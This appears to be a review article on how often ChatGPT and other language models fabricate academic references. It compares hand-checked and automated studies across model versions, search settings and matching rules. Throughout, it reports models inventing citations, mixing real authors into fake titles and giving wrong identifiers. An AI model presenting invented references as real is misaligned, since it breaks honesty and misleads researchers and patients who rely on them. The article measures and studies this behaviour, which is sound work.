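# Fabricated academic references by ChatGPT and other models: measured rates across versions

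## Hand-checked studies: GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, can fabricate references when asked for a bibliography. A fabricated reference lists authors, title, journal and year in the proper format, but the article or book does not exist, or at least nobody can find it after a thorough search. Many researchers call such references "hallucinated", the general term for false content that a model presents as fact. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by February 2023 researchers, most of them in medicine, were looking up its references one by one.

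Fabricated references are hard to spot because most of their parts are genuine. Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, a feature in *Nature*, examine an example from a 2025 study. It attributes a nonexistent article on single-session interventions for mental health to Schleider, Abel and Weisz, in the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology*, volume 18, 2022. Schleider has published on such interventions, and Abel and Weisz have published with Schleider. The journal exists, the volume number suits the year, and the DOI, the code that identifies a paper online, begins like the journal's real DOIs.

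Gravel, D'Amours-Gravel and Osmanlliu (2023), in *Learning to fake it*, found the same pattern when they checked 59 references that ChatGPT gave in support of its answers to medical questions. All 59 had a fitting title, and 56 named either a researcher with earlier work on the topic or a recognised organisation, but 41 did not exist. When asked about haloperidol for delirium in intensive care, ChatGPT cited a randomised, placebo-controlled trial whose title directly addressed the question, but no trial had that title.

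A reference error is a wrong detail, such as the year or a co-author, in a reference to a real work. It is less serious than a fabrication because a reader can usually still find the work. The fabrication rate (fabricated references divided by all the references the model gave) can depend heavily on how much may be wrong before a reference counts as fabricated. *Utilizing artificial intelligence in academic writing* checked the 25 references in a review article on fertility preservation that ChatGPT-4 wrote. Nine were right in every detail, four were invented, and twelve had a correct title with other details made up. The fabrication rate is 16% if only the four invented references count, and 64% if the twelve count as well.

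A model can invent a paper because it writes by predicting the next word from patterns in its training text, as Bhattacharyya, Miller and colleagues (2023) point out in *High Rates of Fabricated and Inaccurate References in ChatGPT-Generated Medical Content*, and this step does not check the result against a library catalogue. The ChatGPT of early 2023 also had no search, so it could not look anything up. In *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, Walters and Wilder (2023) thought this explanation incomplete, because one might expect every reference to be wrong if the model only predicted, and many were right. They suspected that ChatGPT sometimes recognises bibliographic data and copies it exactly.

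Prediction alone may be enough to explain the fabrication, though. Thousands of bibliographies cite a famous paper in nearly the same words, so the most likely text after its authors' names is its actual title. For a paper that few people cite, the most likely text is a title typical of the field. If this is right, fabrication should be worst on topics with little coverage, and numbers should be wrong more often than words, because an article's subject doesn't help predict its page range. Both patterns appear in the counts.

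### The same 42 topics for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Walters and Wilder ran the fullest of the early studies. In the first week of April 2023, they gave the same 42 topics to GPT-3.5, the free version of ChatGPT, and to GPT-4, the subscriber version, which was then a few weeks old. The topics were typical of those that first-year students at American universities write about, such as the health effects of e-cigarettes, the original purpose of Stonehenge, and Brexit and the UK economy. They started a new chat for each topic and used the same prompt to instruct the model to act as an academic researcher and write about 2,000 words with a bibliography of at least five scholarly sources. Both models stopped early, so they typed "Please continue" until the paper was complete, and ignored anything after the first bibliography. This produced 84 papers and 636 references.

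They then searched for all 636 references in Google, Google Scholar, Amazon, PubMed, Scopus, WorldCat, the Directory of Open Access Journals and the sites of publishers and journals. They counted a reference as real if they found a work whose title and authors both matched or nearly matched, so a real article listed under the wrong journal was a reference error rather than a fabrication. Before calling anything fabricated, they browsed the journal issue where it should have appeared and searched the publisher's site. Because the matching rule was lenient and the final check was careful, the resulting fabrication rates are more likely to be too low than too high.

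| Type of work | GPT-3.5: fabricated (references given) | GPT-4: fabricated (references given) |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 73% (128) | 18% (255) |
| Books | 23% (78) | 8% (126) |
| Book chapters | 70% (10) | 70% (23) |
| Websites | 50% (6) | 10% (10) |
| All | 55% (222) | 18% (414) |

Most of the fall in the fabrication rate came from articles. Chapters did not improve, with GPT-3.5 fabricating 7 of 10 and GPT-4 fabricating 16 of 23. Because GPT-3.5 cited only ten chapters, its true rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%, but GPT-4's rate is high even allowing for the small sample. Fabricated articles nearly always named a real journal, while 57% of GPT-3.5's fabricated chapters and 19% of GPT-4's were attributed to books that did not exist.

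Even among the real references, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's contained at least one substantive error. Errors were most common in the numbers, as the prediction account would suggest. GPT-3.5 got the volume, issue or pages wrong in 34% of its references to real articles and chapters, but got the title wrong in only 6% of all its real references.

Combining the two sets of figures gives the share of references that were both real and free of errors. In April 2023, 101 of GPT-3.5's 222 references were real, and 57% of those had no errors, so about 58 of the 222 (26%) were fully correct. For GPT-4, 340 of 414 were real, and 76% of those had no errors, so about 258 of the 414 (62%) were fully correct.

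One might suspect that GPT-4 did better only because it cited more of the things that models get right. Suppose GPT-3.5 had cited GPT-4's mix of publication types while keeping its own fabrication rate for each:

0.73 × 255 + 0.23 × 126 + 0.70 × 23 + 0.50 × 10 ≈ 236

That is 57% of 414, slightly worse than GPT-3.5's actual rate of 55% because GPT-4 cited proportionally fewer books, so the mix of works cited explains none of GPT-4's improvement.

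The improvement looks smaller per paper than per reference. The average number of fabricated references per paper fell only from 2.9 with GPT-3.5 to 1.8 with GPT-4, because GPT-4 gave almost ten references in a typical paper and GPT-3.5 gave about five.

### Why the early rates ran from 17% to 94%

Walters and Wilder also collected six earlier studies of ChatGPT. Of the 732 references in these studies, 51% were fabricated, but the rates varied so much between studies that the average means little. Five of the six studies are medical, including the two already described. Wagner and Ertl-Wagner (2024, online 2023), in *Accuracy of Information and References Using ChatGPT-3*, asked ChatGPT 88 radiology questions. Athaluri, Manthena and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Boundaries of Reality*, had it draft 50 research protocols. Hueber and Kleyer (2023), in *Quality of citation data using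 the natural language processing tool ChatGPT*, tested it on rheumatology. The sixth study, by Terence Day, concerned geography.

| Study | Field | ChatGPT version, as Walters and Wilder list it | References | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | Geography | 3.5 | 18 | 94% |
| Gravel and colleagues | Medicine | 3.5 | 59 | 69% |
| Wagner and Ertl-Wagner | Radiology | 3 | 343 | 64% |
| Hueber and Kleyer | Rheumatology | 4 (uncertain) | 19 | 58% |
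| Bhattacharyya and colleagues | Medicine | 3.5 | 115 | 47% |
| Athaluri and colleagues | Medicine | 3 | 178 | 17% (journal articles only) |

Some of the spread comes from sample size. Day's 94% is 17 of 18 references, which is consistent with a true rate as low as 73%. The radiology study, by contrast, supplies nearly half of the references in the table, and excluding it lowers the pooled rate from 51% to about 39%.

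The measured rate also depends on what counts as "fabricated". Athaluri and colleagues searched for each DOI, reference and title, and accepted any trace of the article online as proof that it existed. Of the 178 references, 69 had a DOI that was dead or belonged to another paper, but they found 41 of those works anyway and could not find the other 28. The topics were probably easy, too, because ChatGPT proposed them itself and was likely to choose ones with plenty of literature, such as the effect of exercise on cognitive function.

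By contrast, Gravel and colleagues took their 20 questions from research articles published in leading medical journals at the end of 2022. ChatGPT's training text stopped in September 2021, so it could not have included the most relevant paper for each question. The researchers asked "Do you have references for this?" only after ChatGPT had answered, so it had to find support for claims it had already made. They had planned to have experts grade how relevant the references were, but switched to counting fabrications when they could not find the first six.

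The fabrication rate can vary widely with the question, even within one study. Bhattacharyya and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for 30 short papers, covering three themes in each of ten medical fields. The rate was 66% for papers on healthcare disparities and about half that for papers on prevention or recent advances. It ranged from 10% in immunology to 75% in pulmonology, but with only 9 to 14 references per field, the ranking is unreliable. The prompt also asked for each paper's PMID, its identifier in the PubMed database, and ChatGPT got it wrong in 93% of references. That is a large part of why only 8 of the 115 references were correct in every detail. The researchers thought accuracy might have been better if they had not asked for the PMID.

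The two studies that disagree most tested the same models in the same spring. Chen and Chen (2023), in *Accuracy of Chatbots in Citing Journal Articles*, questioned GPT-4 about learning health systems, a specialised topic in healthcare research, between 20 April and 6 May 2023, and then asked GPT-3.5 about the same subjects. They found that 53 of the 257 articles GPT-4 cited were fake (21%), close to the 18% that Walters and Wilder found for articles. For GPT-3.5, 159 of 162 were fake (98%), compared with Walters and Wilder's 73%.

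The gap is too wide to be due to chance. Chen and Chen's requests were harder. One prompt asked for ten articles on risk-prediction models built with XGBoost, a machine-learning library, and they remark that narrow topics tended to produce more fakes than broad ones. They also checked more strictly, comparing title, authors, year, volume, issue and pages and treating any article that failed as fake, so some of the 159 may be real articles with wrong details. Oddly, neither difference had much effect on GPT-4's score. Perhaps GPT-4 had retained enough of this literature to handle the harder test and GPT-3.5 had not, but two studies are too few to establish that.

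Chelli, Descamps and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews*, counted a reference as hallucinated if any two of title, first author and year were wrong, a strict rule because a real article with the right title can fail it. They took 11 published systematic reviews of trials on shoulder tendon problems, gave the models each review's inclusion criteria, and asked for trials that met them. Despite the strict rule, GPT-3.5 hallucinated only 55 of 139 references (40%), well below its rate for articles in either of the two studies above. GPT-4 hallucinated 34 of 119 (29%), above its rate in both.

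Bard, the Google chatbot since renamed Gemini, fabricated 95 of its 104 references (91%), a far higher rate than either GPT model's. It tended to repeat the same invented reference with small changes to the title. Only 16 of GPT-4's references, 13 of GPT-3.5's and none of Bard's appeared in the reviews they were meant to reproduce, so even the references that existed were mostly not the ones the task called for. Chelli and colleagues give a total of 471 references, which includes 109 from the human-written reviews and 362 from the models.

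Fabrication rates vary similarly in other studies. Mugaanyi, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Large Language Model Performance and Reliability for Citations and References*, had GPT-3.5 write introductions to academic papers and found that 27% of references in the natural sciences and 23% in the humanities were fabricated. Two nephrology studies, each covering 12 topics, found rates for ChatGPT that differ by about a factor of two. *Examining the Validity of ChatGPT in Identifying Relevant Nephrology Literature* reports that 31% of 610 references were fabricated, while *Navigating the Landscape of Personalized Medicine* reports 16% of 199. The second study also tested Bard and found that 63% of its 112 references were fabricated.

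GPT-3.5's measured fabrication rate ranges from 17% to 98%, depending on the prompt, the topic and the rule for what counts as fabricated. Comparisons within a single study are much more reliable, because the task and the rule stay the same while the model changes. Three of these studies tested both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and GPT-4 fabricated a smaller share of references in all three: 18% against 55%, 21% against 98%, and 29% against 40%. On its own, the last difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, but the other two are far too large to be due to chance. Bard did much worse than ChatGPT in both studies that tested it.

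### GPT-4o and the less studied disorders

Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, tested whether thinly covered topics lead to more fabrication. In June 2025 they asked GPT-4o for literature reviews on major depressive disorder, which has an enormous literature, binge eating disorder, which has a smaller one, and body dysmorphic disorder, which has the smallest of the three. For each disorder they requested one general review and one specialised review on digital treatments. Their prompt resembled Walters and Wilder's but asked for at least 20 references, preferably from the past ten years. They also used much the same rule for counting a reference as real, which required a close match on title and authors.

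GPT-4o gave 176 references, of which 35 (19.9%) were fabricated. The rate was 6% for depression (4 of 68), 28% for binge eating disorder (17 of 60) and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder (14 of 48). Of the 33 fabricated references that included a DOI, 21 linked to a real but unrelated article, so a working link doesn't prove that a reference is real.

The contrast between depression and the other two disorders is what we would expect from the prediction account, and it agrees with what Chen and Chen noticed about narrow topics. However, the evidence is weaker than the total of 176 references suggests, because Linardon and colleagues generated each review only once. The comparison therefore rests on six documents, two per disorder, and references in the same document are not independent of each other. Once a model has invented one paper by a plausible pair of authors, it may well invent more.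 The effect of specialisation was also inconsistent. For binge eating disorder, the specialised review had a much higher fabrication rate than the general one (46% against 17%), while for body dysmorphic disorder the general review had the higher rate (32% against 24%). A second run of the same six prompts might have changed either result.

GPT-4o fabricated 20% of its references, compared with 18% for GPT-4. Linardon and colleagues reported no clear evidence of improvement, but warned that differences in topic and task limit such comparisons. The warning deserves more weight than the finding, because asking for 20 recent references on one disorder pushes a model much further into the obscure literature than asking for five on Stonehenge. GPT-4o's fabrication rate was two-thirds lower than GPT-4's 18% for depression, but more than 50% higher for body dysmorphic disorder. Linardon and colleagues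 also do not report whether GPT-4o could search the web.

The same caution applies to reference errors. Of GPT-4o's 141 real references, 64 (45%) contained at least one error, so 77 of the original 176 (44%) were both real and correct, compared with 62% for GPT-4. But the most common error in GPT-4o's references was a wrong DOI, and Walters and Wilder did not count DOI errors.

A person checking references by hand can open the journal issue, recognise a garbled version of a real paper, and track down a book or web page that an article database leaves out. The work is slow, so these studies cover a few hundred references and rarely repeat a prompt. They established in 2023 that fabrication was common and that GPT-4 did it less than GPT-3.5. They cannot give a general rate for any model, especially the models of late 2026, which are several generations newer. In 2026 *Evaluating the Citation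 Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* reported 195 fabrications among 2,736 references on orthopaedic guidelines, about 7%, and noted that prompts and browsing conditions differed from those of earlier studies. To separate the effect of the model from that of the task, researchers had to give many models identical prompts and use software to check tens of thousands of references against databases.

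## Large automated tests of models without search

A program can check a reference in seconds, so it can check every reference that dozens of models produce. It splits each reference into title, authors, journal and year, then searches several bibliographic databases, because no single database is complete. It scores how closely each search result resembles the reference. The reference counts as real if the best score reaches a threshold the researchers choose, and as fabricated if it doesn't.

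Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, scored each reference from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × (0.6 × title similarity + 0.2 × author overlap + 0.2 × year agreement)

Title similarity here is the number of words the two titles share, divided by the number of distinct words across both titles. Suppose a model names a real paper with the right authors and year but omits the subtitle, giving only 7 of the title's 12 words. The similarity is 7/12 and the score is 75. The program classifies this reference as fabricated at a threshold of 80 and as real at a threshold of 65.

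Other programs compare only titles, so they count a real paper with invented co-authors as real. Yet author errors are the most common kind. Tong, Nie and Zhang (2026), in *CiteAnchor*, traced 252 faulty references to the works behind them, and 185 (73%) had only the authors wrong. They also note that requiring every detail to match can reject correct references, because databases leave out details and a paper's preprint and published version can carry different years.

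### 26 models on biomedical passages

Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, tested models that eight developers released between March 2023 and May 2026. They took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each, and asked the models to supply the missing reference in full, with a PMID or DOI. None of the models had search. Repeated runs gave 24,518 responses.

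The program looked for each title in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar, and the researchers reviewed every near match by hand. They counted a reference as fabricated if its title matched no paper in any of the four. In total, 13,580 responses (55.4%) gave a fabricated reference. Another 30.9% named a real paper with an identifier that led to it, and 12.0% named a real paper without a working identifier. In the remaining 1.7%, the model declined.

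The overall fabrication rate depends on which models were included, and these ranged from leading systems to very small ones. Ministral 3B, a small model from the French company Mistral, had a rate of 98.4%. Together, the five models released in 2026 had a rate of 35.3%, but release date does not reliably predict a single model's rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025, had a rate of only 13.0%.

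The lowest rate was 10.2%, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, but 52.1% of its responses were refusals stating that it could not supply reliable bibliographic information. Among the 47.9% of responses that were answers, the rate was 10.2 / 47.9 = 21.3%, well above Sonnet 4.5's. A request to Opus 4.8 for a reference therefore has about a 10% chance of producing a fabricated one, and a reference it has already supplied has about a 21% chance of being fabricated. If the model had been unable to decline, its rate could have been anywhere from 10% to 62%, depending on how many of the refusals would have been fabricated references instead.

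Claude Haiku 4.5 was the only other model that declined often, at 14.9%. For the remaining models, the more important distinction is between naming a real paper and describing it correctly.

| Model | Real paper with a working identifier | Authors correct, among those | Every detail correct, among all responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 78.7% | 54.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 28.7% | 19.9% |
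| GPT-5.5 | 75.8% | 68.4% | 48.1% |
| GPT-4o | 47.1% | 29.8% | 14% at most |

The 14% for GPT-4o is the two figures before it multiplied together. Since Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest fabrication rate of the models that rarely declined, the rates for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 must lie between 13% and about 24%. GPT-4o's rate was at most 53%.

Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 have nearly equal scores in the first column but very different ones in the last, because Sonnet 4.5 usually got the authors wrong. Across all 26 models, when the paper was real and the identifier worked, the journal was right 97% of the time and the year 96%, but the author list only 52%. Typically the model gave the correct first author and invented the others. Abbreviating the list with "et al." did not count as an error, so the models could have avoided many of these errors by writing "et al." after the first author.

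The passages were probably harder than ordinary requests, because some may have no real paper that fits. In 50 of the 69, the reference that Topaz and colleagues removed was itself a fabrication that had appeared in print. They wanted to see whether the same text would prompt another fabrication. The titles the models gave bore little resemblance to those of the published fabrications, so the models were not copying them.

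Topaz and colleagues treat their comparisons between models as descriptive because the number of responses and the passages covered varied from model to model. Giving every model equal weight barely changes the overall rate (54.7%). They also note that newer models have more recent training data, so an improvement may not mean that a model is better at detecting gaps in its knowledge. They checked only whether a paper existed, not whether it supported the passage.

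### Naser's ten models at two thresholds

Naser tested ten mostly small or mid-priced models on 101 topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. The program extracted 69,557 references and checked them against Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar. The main results use the threshold of 80, but the paper also gives counts at 65.

| Model | References | Fabricated, threshold 80 | Fabricated, threshold 65 |
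|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 3,555 | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 3,293 | 23.3% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8,471 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8,105 | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7,824 | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 6,802 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 7,976 | 48.3% | 18.1% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 7,745 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8,952 | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6,834 | 56.8% | 22.8% |
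| All | 69,557 | 41.7% | 17.4% |

Lowering the threshold from 80 to 65 moves 16,939 references from fabricated to real and cuts the pooled rate by more than half. The lower threshold is closer to the truth. Naser had another model, GPT-4.1-mini with web search, look up 75 references that scored between 65 and 79, and it found 71 of them. It also found 8 of 75 that the program had rejected at both thresholds. If those proportions hold for the whole set, the number of fabricated references is

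(4/75) × 16,939 + (67/75) × 12,089 ≈ 11,700

which is 17% of the total. Most of what the headline figure counts as fabricated is therefore real papers with something wrong in the reference.

Lowering the threshold also shrinks the differences between model generations. At 80, the rate for OpenAI's small model fell from 45.3% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.4% for GPT-5-mini, while the rate for Anthropic's rose from 48.8% for Haiku 3.5 to 56.8% for Haiku 4.5. At 65, the fall was 7 points and the rise was 4 points.

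The pooled fabrication rate of 41.7% is also too low to be an average of only the prompts for recent papers and those for seminal papers, which had rates of 74.1% and 55.0% at the same threshold. The pool must therefore include something else with a much lower rate. Naser does not explain this, but a likely candidate is a task described in the appendix, in which the model received a list of papers and picked the five most relevant. Nearly all picks from a list of real papers would be real.

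The totals fit this explanation well. Each model gave 1,515 responses. Naming papers from memory accounts for 606 of these (101 topics × 2 kinds of prompt × 3 repeats) and a control task without references for 303, which leaves 606 for picking papers from lists. A model that named eight papers from memory each time, the minimum Naser asked for, and picked five from each list would produce 606 × 8 + 606 × 5 = 7,878 references. GPT-4o-mini, Haiku 3.5 and Mistral Small 3 all came within 150 of that total.

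GPT-5-mini produced only 3,555 references. If about 3,000 of those were picks from lists, it named only about 500 papers from memory, and its 11.4% rate is very weak evidence of how well it remembers the literature. The prompt told models to cite only papers they were confident existed, and GPT-5-mini may have followed this instruction more closely than GPT-4o-mini did. That would be a real improvement for users, but it would not mean the model knows more papers. This objection applies less to the rise from Haiku 3.5 to Haiku 4.5, because their totals are much closer. If the pool includes some 30,000 picks, 17% is also too low for references from memory, and the rate at the lower threshold could be as high as 31% without them.

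### GPT-5 and the fixed number of references

Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GHOSTCITE*, found a much higher fabrication rate, 50.92%, for the full-sized GPT-5. They asked 13 models for references in 40 fields of computer science, and 50.3% of the 331,809 references they extracted were fabricated. Rates for individual models ranged from 14.23% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 94.93% for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B.

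These rates pool runs with and without search. DeepSeek's 14.23% is exactly the average of its rates in the two settings. GPT-5's rate without search was 42.5%, which is the fairer figure to compare with Naser's, but it is still far above GPT-5-mini's 11.4%.

The matching rule explains little of the gap. Xu and colleagues compared only titles, with a threshold of 0.9, which allows a long title to differ by a word or two. They checked 400 of the rejected references by hand and found that 392 were fabricated. In Naser's study, GPT-5-mini's rate hardly changes with the threshold.

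The prompt probably matters more. Xu and colleagues required exactly 10, 20 or 30 references and forbade an empty answer, so a model could not list only the few papers it was sure of. The number requested made no consistent difference. Naser asked for at least eight papers but also told the model to leave out any it doubted, and GPT-5-mini seems to have left out most of them. If Naser's pool also includes references picked from lists, the two studies measured quite different things.

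Rates also differed by field. Across all 13 models, Xu and colleagues found a rate of 29% in computation and language, close to the 27% that Naser found for language processing and AI. In digital libraries, a much smaller field, the average was 80%, and GPT-5's rate was 93%.

Two models appear in all three studies, and their results show that a rate measured in one study may not hold in another. DeepSeek-V3.1 fabricated 14.7% of references without search in GhostCite and 14.0% at Naser's lower threshold, while Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fabricated 44.2% and 11.8%. In the biomedical test, DeepSeek named a real paper with a working identifier 45% of the time, and Maverick 37%. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) attributes such conflicting results to differences in how researchers ask for references, which details they check and what they count as a hallucination.

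### What models remember and what they improvise

Despite all these differences, the larger of two models from the same family does better. Llama 4 Maverick beat the smaller Scout in both studies that tested the pair, and GPT-5-mini beat GPT-5-nano. In the biomedical test, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a real paper with a working identifier 35% of the time, compared with 13% for the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. *An Expert-grounded benchmark of General Purpose LLMs in LCA* (2025), which covers the environmental assessment of products, also found generally lower fabrication rates in larger models, although its samples were too small to distinguish a rate of several percent from zero.

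Models also fabricate references to recent work more often than references to older work. All ten models Naser tested fabricated more when asked for recent papers than for seminal ones. In GhostCite, 28% of the references dated 2000 were fabricated, compared with 99% of those dated 2025.

Both patterns fit the idea that models recall much-cited papers and make up the rest. A larger model can retain more papers, and a recent paper has had little time to be cited. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, tested this idea more directly by asking GPT-4.1 for five papers on each of 20 computer science topics and checking all 100 references by hand. Fifteen were completely correct, 68 named a real paper with some details wrong, and 17 were fabricated.

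GPT-4.1's references to real papers matched the true records more closely when the papers had more citations (a correlation of 0.75 with the logarithm of the citation count). Niimi estimates that the model begins to recall details rather than make them up at around 90 citations, and finds nearly verbatim references from about 1,250. These numbers are rough because there were so few references, and they are not direct evidence that obscurity causes fabrication, because a paper that does not exist has no citation count.

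GPT-4.1's accuracy on titles and first authors rose steadily with a paper's citation count, starting at low counts, while its accuracy on co-authors and journals stayed near zero until around 1,000 citations. People discussing a paper usually mention its title and first author, but the full author list rarely appears outside a bibliography. This would explain why Topaz and colleagues kept finding a correct first author followed by invented ones. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026), which collected about 12,000 references from each of several models, also found that authors were the least accurate detail in every model.

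Niimi found no relation between a paper's citation count and whether GPT-4.1 got its year right, and suspects that the model guesses a year when the topic was active. In the biomedical test, however, the year was right 96% of the time when the identifier worked, compared with 65% when the paper was real but no identifier worked. Selection may explain the high figure, because a model that can reproduce an eight-digit PMID has probably retained the whole record.

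Niimi also found that GPT-4.1 combined genuine parts into fabricated references, as ChatGPT did in 2023. This can happen even with well-known papers. For a paper on generative adversarial networks with 19,612 citations, GPT-4.1 gave the right authors but added "A Review and New Perspectives" to the title, apparently confusing the paper with surveys on the same subject.

If a model recalls real references from memory but not fabricated ones, repeating a request should return the same real references and different fabricated ones. Xu and colleagues measured repetition as one minus the ratio of different titles to total references, so 0 means no title was repeated. GPT-5 scored 0.51 on its real references and 0.04 on its fabricated ones. Real references scored higher than fabricated ones for all 13 models.

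Naser also found that repeated references were more likely to be real. References that a model gave in only one of three runs were real 29% of the time, compared with 89% for those it gave in at least two. Agreement between different models was an even better sign, with 96% of titles real when three or more models gave them. Naser suggests using both kinds of agreement as easy filters. If the data include references picked from lists, though, these figures are too favourable, because every model would have been choosing from the same real papers.

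GhostCite's measure has a smaller bias in the same direction. It doesn't count a repeat when a model changes one word of an invented reference, as Bard did in 2023. But near-repeats would have to be very common to close a gap as wide as GPT-5's, so the test still supports the recall account.

Niimi and Naser offer different explanations for why models fabricate references when they could decline to give any. Niimi points to training that rewards a confident answer over "I don't know", and to prompts that don't allow that answer. Naser argues that asking for references causes the fabrication, because the models gave none in 3,030 responses to questions that did not ask for any. However, the prompt for those questions told the models not to cite anything, so the result shows only that they followed the instruction.

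### Models released since May 2026

No large count of academic references seems to cover the models released since May 2026, but there are signs that they remember more. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) tested models on recent research questions and found that the stronger ones recalled more of the papers behind them. *Priced Guidance* (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 the titles of 849 papers and asked what each had studied and found. The model's recall was high for papers up to November 2025 and then dropped sharply. Newer training data lets models recall later papers, but papers more recent than that data are still a problem for a model without search.

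The closest available count is of legal citations. *NitiBench+* (2026) tested 33 models on questions about Thai law and checked whether each section they cited from memory existed. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 invented none of its 6,157 citations, Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of 4,940, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon invented one of 3,692. The test is not trivial, since the 33 models together invented 19,815 citations. But while checking for existence would catch almost every wrong guess at a paper's title, it misses many wrong guesses at a section number, because a country has a limited number of statutes, with sections numbered in order, and a wrong number often belongs to a real section.

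## Tests of models that can search

A model with search can look up a paper instead of citing it from memory. It sends a query to a search engine or a bibliographic database, and software adds the results to the model's input. A result is usually a title, a web address and a few lines of text, and the model can often open the page to read more. If the model copies the title, authors, journal and year from a catalogue record, the cited work almost certainly exists.

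A model that can search may still get a reference wrong. It can skip the search and answer from memory, or find a different paper with a similar title. Even when it finds the right paper, it may use a half-remembered detail instead of the one on the page.

### The same models with search on and off

Xu and colleagues gave all 13 of their models the same prompts with search on and off. The average fabrication rate was 52.7% without search and 54.8% with it. For nine of the models, the rate changed by less than one percentage point. Search lowered the rate from 75.8% to 68.1% for Baidu's ERNIE, but the rate rose from 42.5% to 59.0% for GPT-5 and from 75.8% to 94.5% for ByteDance's Seed. Xu and colleagues concluded that search had no consistent effect.

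A likelier explanation is that most of the models hardly searched. Microsoft's Phi-4 had a rate of 87.47% with search off and 87.48% with it on, and rates that close would be unlikely if it had been looking papers up. Xu and colleagues reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that relays requests to many companies' models, and they caution that its settings may not give access to each company's full search system. Their prompt also asked for references "based on your knowledge", which does little to encourage searching. The runs with search also used chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons step by step before it answers, so even a real change in the rate could have come from the reasoning.

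Seed's rise is weaker evidence than it looks. Its overall rate was 78.64%, so the share *x* of its references that came from runs with search must satisfy

75.78 × (1 − x) + 94.50 × x = 78.64

which gives x ≈ 0.15, or about 1,700 references. Most of Seed's output with search was probably in the wrong format and dropped out of the count. The same calculation for GPT-5 gives an even split, with about 14,000 references in each setting. Its rise is therefore too large to be chance, but the cause is unclear.

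In September 2025, *Nature* published a news article, *Can researchers stop AI making up citations?*, for which Akari Asai of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence tested GPT-5. According to an excerpt on the website Human Progress, GPT-5 got 39% of its citations wrong without internet access, half as many as GPT-4o. The article counts citations that were "fabricated or muddled", so the 39% probably includes real references with errors as well as fabricated ones.

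The comparison with GPT-4o goes back to Asai's own research. *OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2026) presented a system that searches a collection of scientific papers and cites what it finds. In the paper's experiments, GPT-4o hallucinated 78–90% of its citations, according to a summary by Nature Asia. Half of 78% is 39%, so the two reports are consistent. GPT-4o fabricated only 20% of its references in the mental health study by Linardon and colleagues, but Turner (2026) notes that the OpenScholar questions asked for recent literature, which models without search handle worst.

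Asai also tested GPT-5 with web access, on open-ended computer science questions. It scored 55% for correctness, compared with 54% for human scientists and 57% for a version of OpenScholar. The score depends partly on how well the citations support the answer, so comparing it with the 39% would not show the effect of search. OpenAI tested GPT-5 with and without browsing, but on factual claims about people and places rather than on references. Its error rate was 1.4% without browsing and 0.8% with it.

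What the model searches probably matters too. OpenScholar draws on 45 million scientific papers, and its citations were about as accurate as those of human experts. Asai recalled that an early version using Google's search data "wasn't very good on its own" (University of Washington, *In a study, AI model OpenScholar synthesizes scientific research and cites sources*, 2026).

### Chatbots in ordinary use

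*Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* tested the chatbot in February and March 2026 with its default settings, which most people use and which let the chatbot decide whether to search. The researchers turned 70 recommendations from four orthopaedic guidelines into questions, and five medical students each put all 70 to ChatGPT-5 from their own paid accounts. Of the 2,736 references in the 350 responses, 7.13% were fabricated and 49.34% were correct in all seven details checked. The PubMed number was wrong most often (37%), followed by the title (31%) and the page range (27%).

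The fabrication rate may be slightly too high, because the researchers also counted real studies as fabricated if PubMed did not list them. More importantly, they did not record when ChatGPT searched or compare the results with search turned off. The errors suggest that ChatGPT often wrote references from memory. Some PubMed numbers were off by a single digit, and some titles combined those of two similar papers. Neither error should happen when a model copies a record.

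The correct references were also concentrated in certain responses. Of the 350 responses, 28 (8%) had no errors in their references. If each reference had an independent 49% chance of being fully correct, a typical response with eight references would be free of errors only 0.35% of the time (0.4934⁸ ≈ 0.0035). This pattern would arise if ChatGPT searched for some questions and relied on memory for others, but it could also arise if some questions were harder than others.

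McCavitt and colleagues had earlier asked GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, questions about one of the four guidelines, the one on hip fractures. They found that 7.9% of its 2,556 references were fabricated. The ChatGPT-5 researchers advise against reading the difference between the two figures as a slight improvement, because the prompts, guidelines, accounts and browsing conditions all differed. The difference is also small enough to be due to chance.

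GPT-4o mini did far worse on other medical topics. Ettien, Downing and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches*, had librarians ask six chatbots for articles on low-bacteria diets and on "teach-back", a method of checking that patients understand their instructions when they leave hospital. The librarians then asked each chatbot for more articles up to three times. The study appeared in October 2026, but the librarians collected the answers in August and September 2024, when ChatGPT's free users mostly got GPT-4o mini.

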